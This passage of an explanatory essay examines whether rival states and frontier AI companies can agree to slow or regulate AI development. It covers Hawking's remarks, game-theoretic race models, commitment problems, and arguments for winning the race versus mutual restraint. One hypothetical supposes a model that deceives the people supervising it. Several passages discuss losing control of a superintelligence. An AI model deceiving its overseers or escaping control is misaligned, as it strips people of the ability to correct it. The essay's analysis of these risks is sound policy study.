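# Can rival governments and companies agree on how AI is developed?

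## Hawking's doubt and what an orderly policy would require

Companies and governments in several countries are competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Since the mid-2010s, scientists, executives and officials have argued over whether these competitors could agree on how fast to go, or on what safety conditions. The physicist Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) voiced one of the best-known doubts. His comments on the subject are scattered across lectures and interviews, and he was neither an AI researcher nor a scholar of international politics. It is easy to read too much into these remarks, so the wording and occasion of each one matter.

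Hawking expressed this doubt in a video lecture to GMIC, a technology conference in Beijing, in late April 2017. Hawking (2017), in *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园*, said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. He said that others were confident that people could "command the rate of technology for a decently long time" and expected AI to fulfil its promise of solving many of the world's problems, but that he was "not so sure".

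Just before expressing this doubt, Hawking describes what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He says such an AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. In this context, his doubt is about whether people, united or divided, could keep up with such a machine, rather than about politics. A single world laboratory with no rivals would face the same problem.

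The "others" were probably one man, Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot called Cleverbot. In December 2014 the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* set Hawking's warning beside Carpenter's more hopeful view that "we will remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time". The phrase is too odd for coincidence, and the Beijing lecture also reuses, almost word for word and without credit, Carpenter's remark that AI might help humans infinitely, sideline them or destroy them. Hawking's paraphrase introduces the question of pace by changing Carpenter's claim that humans will stay in charge into a claim that they will command the *rate*. These are different claims, because a society could keep control of its machines and still be unable to slow their arrival.

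Hawking's *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (2018), a chapter of the posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, repeats the passage nearly unchanged, but this time a political point follows. The next paragraph uses the words "for example" to introduce militaries that are considering an arms race in autonomous weapons, which choose and destroy their own targets. Hawking asks where such a race would end and whether anyone should want that outcome. This is the closest he comes in print to connecting his doubt about pace to rivalry between states, but the connection is loose. "For example" may introduce another danger of AI rather than a reason why humans cannot control its speed. He also says that the best time to stop the race is now, which would make little sense if nobody could stop it.

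### Aggression, arms races and world government

Hawking made his remarks on human nature to *The Times* about seven weeks before the Beijing lecture, when he spoke to the paper to mark an honour from the City of London. Sulleyman (2017), in *Without a ‘world government’ technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking*, quotes him as saying that aggression has brought survival advantages since civilisation began and is "hard-wired into our genes by Darwinian evolution". He said technology has now advanced so far that this aggression "may destroy us all by nuclear or biological war", and that people need to control the instinct by logic and reason. Whether he was right about the biology is a separate empirical question. Aggression was a recurring theme for him. In Live Science's *Stephen Hawking*, a February 2015 report on his tour of London's Science Museum, he names it as the human failing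 he would most like to correct.

Hawking mentioned AI elsewhere in the interview, not in the sentence about genes. HuffPost UK reported that he counted it, along with climate change, among the threats to humanity's future. He said people had to identify such threats sooner and act "before they get out of control", which "might mean some form of world government". He immediately objected that such a government "might become a tyranny".

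Hawking's most explicit remark about rivalry over AI dates from June 2016, when he told the interviewer Larry King that governments "seem to be engaged in an AI arms race". According to GeekWire, he meant the design of planes and weapons with intelligent technologies, and he complained that directly beneficial projects, such as better medical screening, seemed to be a lower priority for funding. The Associated Press quoted him as saying in the same interview that humans "have not become less greedy or less stupid", but he went on to cite pollution and overcrowding as his worries there. He had addressed commercial rivalry in a May 2014 article for The Independent, written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article described self-driving cars and voice assistants as symptoms of an "IT arms race" fuelled by unprecedented investment.

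Hawking had one good chance to say how anyone might restrain the competitors. After the Beijing lecture, Kai-Fu Lee, the head of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, told him that restraining humans is much harder than restraining AI, and asked what to do about large internet companies that cannot discipline themselves when so much money is at stake. Hawking replied that the use of personal information should be banned and that strong encryption would help. This was a reasonable answer, since Lee's complaint was largely about data, but it did not address companies that compete to build stronger AI.

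The argument that inherited aggression and rivalry will defeat any coordinated policy for AI therefore combines the doubt about pace that Hawking expressed in Beijing with his remarks on inherited aggression in *The Times* and on an arms race in the Larry King interview. None of these statements contains the whole argument, and Hawking did not draw its conclusion.

If anything, he leaned the other way. He asked his Beijing audience to join in calling for international treaties and signing letters to governments, and said he had supported the United Nations negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, which had just begun. He suggested in passing that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" and direct research towards making AI benefit society as well as making it more capable. He told *The Times* that he thought the human race would "rise to meet these challenges". *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote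 at Web Summit Opening Night* (Startup Reporter, 2017) reports that in November 2017, four months before his death, he again called himself an optimist, provided that people recognise the dangers and prepare for them well in advance. He never explained how rivals who want a treaty but distrust one another could reach one that lasts.

Some commenters on the *Times* interview saw that gap. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking calls for ‘world government’ to stop a robot uprising*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that much better global governance might be necessary, and that he was not sure humanity could survive indefinitely as "a world divided against itself". Amy Webb, who led the forecasting firm Future Today Institute, also wanted countries to agree on AI standards but doubted that they would do so in time, given how little they had managed on climate change. Both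 were worried about institutions and timing rather than human nature.

### Who competes, and what speed is worth

The main competitors include a small number of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their closest Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The US and Chinese governments regulate these companies, buy from them and treat their success as a national interest. The US government also restricts the export of advanced chips to China. Worry about AI has not stopped people from competing to develop it. Elon Musk signed an open letter with Hawking in January 2015 calling for research into AI's effects on society, then co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year and started xAI in 2023.

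These companies compete to carry out larger and better training runs. A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the process that sets them. Computers feed the model a fragment of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks, such as writing a working program, and the adjustments strengthen whatever led to success.

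Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In round numbers, one AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Twenty thousand such chips, working for a hundred days at 40 per cent of their full speed, perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. At tens of thousands of dollars apiece, the chips cost hundreds of millions, not counting the building, electricity or staff. The final training run is only part of the compute a developer needs, because the same chips are also used for many smaller experiments beforehand and for answering users' requests afterwards.

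This cost is the main reason so few companies can reach the frontier. It is also why so many proposals for control begin with compute. Chips are physical objects that only a few firms make, so they are easier to control than research ideas, which spread through conversation, or finished models, which can be sent across a border as files.

Developers have a financial reason to hurry. In his Beijing lecture, Hawking said that once research yields products, "even small improvements in performance, are worth large sums", which pay for more research. Many customers can easily switch to a better AI model, so the developer with the best one attracts revenue and investment, which it can spend on computing power to train the next. It also pays for each training run before earning anything from the model, which loses value as soon as a rival releases a better one. A company that holds a model back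 for six months of extra safety tests may therefore lose some income permanently, whereas a company without rivals would only postpone it. It is clearer that such a delay would reduce income than by how much.

Governments want AI for the power it could give them. At the opening of a Cambridge research centre in October 2016, Hawking warned that AI could bring "new ways for the few to oppress the many", according to the transcript published with the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. Two years later, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, he imagined machines that outwit financial markets, invent faster than human researchers and manipulate political leaders. A government that takes such possibilities seriously has reason to fear coming second even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. Its position is usually measured by its lead, the time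 by which one developer or country is ahead of another, which is generally a matter of months. If AI systems come to do much of the research on their successors, a lead of a few months might widen without further effort, and that prospect makes each month look more valuable than the last.

The resulting pressure is called race dynamics. Each competitor moves faster and takes less care because the others might do the same. Even two cautious and peaceable companies can produce it if neither can see what the other is doing, so it does not depend on the inherited aggression that worried Hawking.

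### What would count as an orderly, coordinated policy

Hawking called for treaties on AI without saying what they should contain. For the words "orderly" and "coordinated" to mean much, a policy has to meet four conditions:

1. It covers every developer able to reach the frontier.
2. It limits the pace of development or sets safety conditions for it.
3. The parties can check whether the others are keeping to it.
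4. It holds when one party would gain by breaking it.

Full coverage requires everyone with the chips and skill to train a frontier model to sign the agreement, or at least comply with it. It does not require every country to sign. The list of those who must comply is short now, but it could grow as chips get cheaper and methods spread, so an agreement that covers all the right companies one year may miss one the next.

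Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, for example by capping the compute in any one training run or pausing once models reach an agreed level of ability. A safety condition might instead require that a model pass certain tests before its developer trains a stronger one, which slows only the developers whose models fail. Two governments could disagree entirely about the right speed and still accept the same tests.

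Checking compliance, which the arms control literature calls verification, matters because a party that cannot observe its rival's restraint may suspect it of training in secret, and then has much the same reason to race as if there were no agreement. But verification alone does not make a promise hold, because a party may be able to prove a breach and have no way to respond. Political scientists speak of a commitment problem when parties cannot make a binding promise because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Within a country, courts and police largely solve this problem. No court can compel Washington or Beijing, so an agreement between them has to deter cheating through quick detection and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating.

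Hawking's own suggestions fare very differently against these conditions. The 2015 open letter meets none of them, because it was written to call for research. Unilateral restraint, in which a company slows down without any promise that its rivals will do the same, limits pace but covers only that company. A national law can bind every developer within its territory and be enforced in court, but it doesn't bind foreign competitors. World government would satisfy all four conditions in theory, but it is the only one of these arrangements that Hawking feared. A treaty among the few states that host frontier developers falls somewhere in between. It could clearly cover the right companies and set limits for them, but it is much harder to say whether anyone could check compliance, or whether the treaty would survive the first time a party could gain by cheating.

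There are three views on whether rivals can agree on how AI is developed. Some think rivals won't reach a lasting agreement, because each gains too much from speed and trusts the others too little. Others think order is possible but will have to come from a leader far enough ahead to set the terms, or from deterrence, with states threatening to punish or sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. A third group thinks agreement is possible because the competitors are few, share the danger and depend on chips that inspectors could count.

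## The case that rivalry will defeat agreement

Pessimists often make this case by imagining a careless developer. In December 2015, just after Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to win. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) reasoned that Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because he skips years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the smartest researchers would all see the danger and join Dr. Good, but by the end of the essay he feared that humanity would blunder into extinction because "cooperation problems are too hard for us".

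This version depends on somebody in the race not caring about the danger. If everyone understood it, there would be no Dr. Amoral and perhaps no problem. In the stronger argument, competitors race even though they understand the risk, wish nobody harm and would prefer that nobody raced.

### Why two sensible states would race

Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold back or race to build an AI powerful enough to give its owner the upper hand. The payoffs, which are only illustrative, measure how good each outcome is for a state, with 0 for a catastrophe that ruins both.

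If both states hold back, each gets 60. If one races alone, it hurries, and the world survives with probability 0.7. If the world survives, the racer gets 100 and the other state 20, so their expected payoffs are 70 and 14. If both race, they hurry even more, and the world survives with probability 0.5. Each is equally likely to win, so each state's expected payoff is half the average of 100 and 20, which is 30.

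| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 60, B 60 | A 14, B 70 |
| **A races** | A 70, B 14 | A 30, B 30 |

If B holds back, A gets 70 by racing and 60 by holding back. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 14 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race, and each ends up with 30 and an even chance of catastrophe, when each could have had 60 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

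Neither state is malicious or mistaken about the risk. Each would rather lose to its rival, which is still worth 20, than see the world ruined. A treaty will not work unless it changes the payoffs, because otherwise breaking it is still worth 70 and keeping it only 60.

The conclusion depends on the numbers, and changing one of them can make restraint stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that would lead a state to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

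It may also seem far-fetched that a government would accept a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe to move from 60 to 70. The precedent usually cited is the first atomic bomb. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look improbable, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until after the test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and his co-authors attribute the decision to press ahead partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. That explains the start of the project better than the test, which took place two months after Germany surrendered. The risk was also far below 30 per cent by then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk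 of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, but this is a forecast.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Real competitors also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice, and much of the later work builds on it.

Each team has a capability c, which is how well it would do in the race if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, because no other team finishes. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number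 e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. Or it can undercut the leader. To make up the gap it has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, and since it would then win, this is worth almost exactly s − Δ. Undercutting pays if

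s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

A leader that chooses more safety than Δ/e therefore loses the race, and one that chooses less takes extra risk when Δ/e would have been enough to win. So the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At e = 0.4, it can raise safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. At e = 0.2, it can be completely safe. The follower never builds anything in this model, but its willingness to take risks limits how careful the leader can be.

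Leads vary, so Armstrong and his co-authors also work out the average risk. They draw each team's capability at random, evenly between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race and skipping precautions gains little. With two teams, small leads are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a lead Δ is 2(μ − Δ)/μ². Weighting the risk 1 − Δ/e by this density and adding it up over all leads from 0 to e gives, when e is no larger than μ,

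average risk = e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

The paper's formula for any number of teams reduces to the same expression when there are two. With μ = 1, the average risk is 67 per cent at e = 1 and 35 per cent at e = 0.4. Raising μ to 2 lowers the risk at e = 1 to 42 per cent.

More teams usually increase the risk. With μ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 per cent, because the best two of five are likely to be closer together. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

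The results on information surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. These are the risks that their formulas give for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, e = 0.4** | 0% | 52% | 35% |

Development is always safest when no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals', but that would be hard to arrange. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy between bitter rivals in a race that depends mostly on skill, but safer when the rivals are less hostile and skipping precautions counts for more. Under openness, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader could lose by being careful. Under secrecy, it comes from weak teams that skip precautions to try to win, and one of those can win only if all the others are weak too. Rivals therefore may not calm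 down once they can see each other's work.

### Why a promise may not hold

In the payoff table, cheating pays immediately. A commitment problem can defeat an agreement even when both sides are content with it today.

The political scientist James Fearon made this idea central to the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and there is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer. He found essentially two answers. States may have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the settlement.

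A small example shows how the second problem works. Two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Today they are evenly matched, so each has a half chance of winning the remaining 80, which makes fighting worth 40 to each. A offers B a permanent 45 and keeps 55, and both prefer this to war. But next year A will have a new weapon that gives it a 90 per cent chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth 72 to A, so it will no longer accept 55. B expects this and attacks now, even if A made its offer sincerely.

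For AI, B's attack might be a strike on data centres, or a crash programme of its own while it still has a chance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to a race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence. A pact to limit AI development faces the same difficulty. Two governments might both want a pause this year, but neither can guarantee what it would do if its researchers found a shortcut next year.

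Fear can also grow without anyone planning to break a promise. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. They respond in kind, and the first state may end up no safer. Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack had the advantage over defence and when outsiders couldn't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive work on AI is hard to tell from offensive work, because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find weaknesses in a rival's. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack over defence.

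Rapid shifts in power make both problems worse. Suppose A's new weapon raised its chance of winning only from 50 to 55 per cent. Fighting next year would then be worth 44 to A, less than the 55 it agreed to, so the deal would survive. A gradual shift gives states time to adjust the terms. It also lets a nervous state see what its rival is building before it responds. If a lead of a few months could become decisive, waiting would itself be dangerous.

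Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect some technology races to produce sudden shifts of this kind. They quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world". Even if that claim is false, it can cause trouble if governments believe it. Still, a country can leave a seemingly decisive advantage largely unused. Alexander, though pessimistic, observed that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage after 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

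### What later models change

The 2013 model does not include time. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race of many rounds and find that regulating it helps only under certain conditions. In their model, a developer that ignores safety moves s times as fast as a careful one, but runs a risk p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

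Suppose first that the finish is near, so that the final prize is worth far more than anything a developer earns along the way. If the prize is 1 and winnings are counted per unit of time, two careful developers get ½ each. Two careless ones finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability p, so they get s(1 − p)/2 each. Both therefore do better if both are careful, provided p is more than 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), and leaves its rival nothing. Careful behaviour spreads only if it earns more than careless behaviour against an even mix of the two types, which requires p to be more than 1 − 1/(3s).

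If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the gap between these thresholds runs from a 33 to a 78 per cent risk. Within that range, developers become careless even though all of them would gain from being careful, and regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, fear of the setback is enough to keep them careful. Below 33 per cent, Han and his colleagues find that developers are better off taking the risk and that regulation would hold them back.

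That last finding counts only the racers' welfare. Han and his colleagues report the same thresholds when the racers share the setback among themselves, but that version also leaves out people outside the race. A company may reasonably accept a 30 per cent chance of ruining its own project, but the calculation doesn't justify taking the same chance of ruining everyone else.

The outcome also depends on the length of the race. When the final prize is far away, what developers earn each round matters more, and careful developers do better than careless ones in many cases. With a setback risk of 60 per cent, careless developers take over in a short race but lose out in a long one. So the pessimistic result applies mainly when competitors think the finish is close.

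The earlier warning about openness also depends on how much luck affects who wins. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu and his co-authors add luck, and use a number, m, to measure how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20. When m is low, luck plays a large part, so cutting corners gains little and both states take more care. In one set of calculations with strong enmity, openness was safer than secrecy when m was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect m to rise as a technology matures and the path to success becomes clearer. If they are right, rivals would do well to share information early in a race, but sharing it near the finish might make them more reckless.

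They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented much of that build-up. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 set off the space race by showing openly how close the two countries were. Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases don't test it.

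The 2013 model may be too optimistic in one respect. It includes only the risk from the winner's carelessness, although a losing developer's experiments could also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors add this possibility, overall safety falls, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so has less reason to be cautious.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race in which each state can, in every period, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that the model combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race.

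In the 2013 model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer. But when states can wait, a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie. A follower that is hopelessly behind gives up, while a capable one with a lot to lose may gamble on a technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it caught up, it could compete without gambling. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

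Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful technology immediately if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, both wait, and they deploy only a weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make a disaster more likely overall because both states would stop waiting, though larger cuts would still make one less likely.

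These models differ on leads and openness, but the ones that quantify enmity have similar results for it. In the work of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their respective co-authors, greater enmity never lowers the risk and often raises it. Anything that makes losing less frightening would help, even if the rivals kept competing.

### How far the argument depends on its assumptions

Sharing the prize can make losing less frightening. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the 2013 model by having developers pledge to give away a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. If w measures how much they dislike the money going to good causes, on the same scale as e, the pledge reduces their effective enmity to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw). The leader with a lead of 0.2 and e = 1 faced an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If w is 0.4, that risk falls to 68 per cent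 when developers pledge half the profits and to 32 per cent when they pledge four-fifths.

This pledge could suit companies better than governments. Companies can divide profits, but a state seems unlikely to give away four-fifths of a military advantage. Bova and his co-authors acknowledge that the pledge also has a commitment problem, because a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would enforce it.

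A stronger objection to the pessimists' argument is that the contest may repeat. Suppose the payoffs in the first table are for one year of a contest with no fixed end. A state that cheats gets 70 instead of 60 in the first year, but if its rival then races every year in response, the cheat gets 30 a year instead of 60 from then on. A state gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each year at least a quarter as much as the year before. Fear of retaliation could therefore sustain restraint without a court or a world government.

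Pessimists can reply that in a race for decisive power, retaliation comes only after the cheat has won. Results from Han and his colleagues partly support this. Their model includes developers that start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy makes no difference when the prize is near, but it helps careful behaviour survive when the prize is far off and carelessness is hard to detect. Much therefore depends on whether AI development has a finish line or is a long series of advances that rivals can match.

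The players in these models also choose without negotiating. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk alone changes little, because a state that intends to cheat will make the same promises as one that doesn't. Negotiation can help if the rivals have something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both sides have reason to keep to the pact without outside enforcement. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

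Finally, the players in the payoff table all know the odds of survival, but no government knows them for advanced AI, and two governments may estimate them very differently. If A thinks a race is nearly safe, B's fear of catastrophe won't restrain A. States may also misjudge their rivals, as the United States did over missiles. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to take the prospect of an atomic bomb seriously, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

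People may not respond to the odds even when they know them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but added to a private risk of harm that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The planned comparison between these groups did not show the expected effect of risk on behaviour. Early habits, the opponent's moves and fear of falling behind explained the choices better. A simple game can't show how governments would act, and the lack of a clear effect doesn't prove that the participants ignored the danger. But if officials reacted similarly, convincing them that AI is more dangerous would slow a race less than the payoff table implies.

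## The case for order through a leader or through deterrence

In the 2013 race model, a developer with a large enough lead can be completely safe, because no rival can overtake it by neglecting safety. Some people who doubt that rivals will ever agree base a policy on this, arguing that if the right country gets far enough ahead, it can slow down when it needs to and then offer everyone else terms. Others don't trust any country with such a lead. They expect rivals to prevent one by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

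### Winning first and offering terms afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for winning the race to superintelligence in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he expected superintelligence to give its owners a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the United States and its allies to reach it before China, by a large enough margin that they could give up some of their lead.

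Suppose a developer is twelve months ahead when tests show that its newest model deceives the people supervising it. It can spend nine months fixing the problem and still finish three months ahead. If it were only two months ahead, it would have to choose between fixing the model and winning. A lead may also make bargaining easier, since a rival that expects to lose has more reason to quit the race in return for a share of the benefits.

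Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a version with more allies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would use its control of the chip supply to get ahead in AI and achieve "robust military superiority". It would then offer AI's benefits to other countries that cooperated.

Amodei's later essays explain why he thinks the timing matters. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models and might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. He compared the arrival of powerful AI to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. One of his worries is that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power.

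In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also proposed that members of the coalition share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, then any country willing to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

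This plan could end in something close to a general agreement, but the founders would write its terms. China's government would probably find the condition on repression hard to accept without changing how it rules. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the policy, because Anthropic is one of the companies whose lead it would protect.

American officials have also argued for winning the AI race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human abilities. A month later, Katzke and Futerman observed that the idea had so far had little effect on policy, and that most American politicians wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally.

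The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, is closer to that general aim. Its central argument is that the country with the largest AI industry and the most users will set the world's standards and gain economic and military power from them. It therefore favours lighter regulation at home and exports of American AI to allies. Amodei thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a matter of trade policy, because he expects AI to reset the balance of power, as nuclear weapons did. But a country that leads in sales gives its rivals less cause for panic than one about to acquire a decisive weapon.

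The argument that a lead gives a country time is easier to defend than the promise that it will offer rivals good terms afterwards. A country that expects to be dominant next year has a commitment problem, because nobody could then make it honour a deal. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it later. He raises the possibility of training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that safeguard, but he thinks the United States might be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly.

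### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against people like Aschenbrenner. They grant that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. These assumptions give a state most of its reason to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also make racing self-defeating in three ways.

The first danger is war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it can stop that power from retaliating with its missiles. A government that sees a rival about to acquire this ability may attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first, hoping that a cyberattack or limited strike won't lead to a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple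 Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

If spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps pace and the lead disappears. Better security could prevent this, but it would give the rival more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid both outcomes. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, but that would be difficult with a project that needs so many chips and so much power. Or the rival might believe it could still come first, but then the leader would have no spare months for safety work.

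Even a leader that avoided war could lose control of what it built. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, because slower progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden leap leaves researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. A project that stayed under control could still endanger democracy at home. The company, official or agency in charge would have the same advantage over its own country that the country had over the rest of the world, which would make a coup much easier.

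Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back, and races if it doesn't. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches this description only if each cell gives the column player's payoff first.)

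If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q to it and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is therefore better whenever q is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

That figure depends heavily on how bad it is to race alone. In the earlier payoff table for states A and B, a lone racer had a 70 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and racing alone was worth 70 against 60 for mutual restraint. Suppose the threat of attack lowers that chance to 55 per cent. Racing alone is then worth 55, and neither state wants to break a pact that it expects the other to keep. But restraint while the other side races is worth only 11, against 30 for racing too, so a state needs to be 79 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Both sets of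 numbers describe an assurance game, but the second would be much harder to settle peacefully. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint, but imperfect inspections might not be enough in that case.

### The reply to the trap

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example that favours racing. In it, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Racing therefore carries a 10 per cent risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20 per cent for holding back, so the United States races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would too.

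The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy at home, the strongest parts of Katzke and Futerman's case. A 10 per cent chance that racing leads to a ruinous war would raise the total risk of racing to 19 per cent, removing almost all of its advantage. The answer therefore depends on guesses about war and China's intentions that no government can make with much confidence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supplies a more formal reply, which compares the race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a surprise nuclear attack succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D, and the attack costs I in either case. Attacking pays only if

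V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

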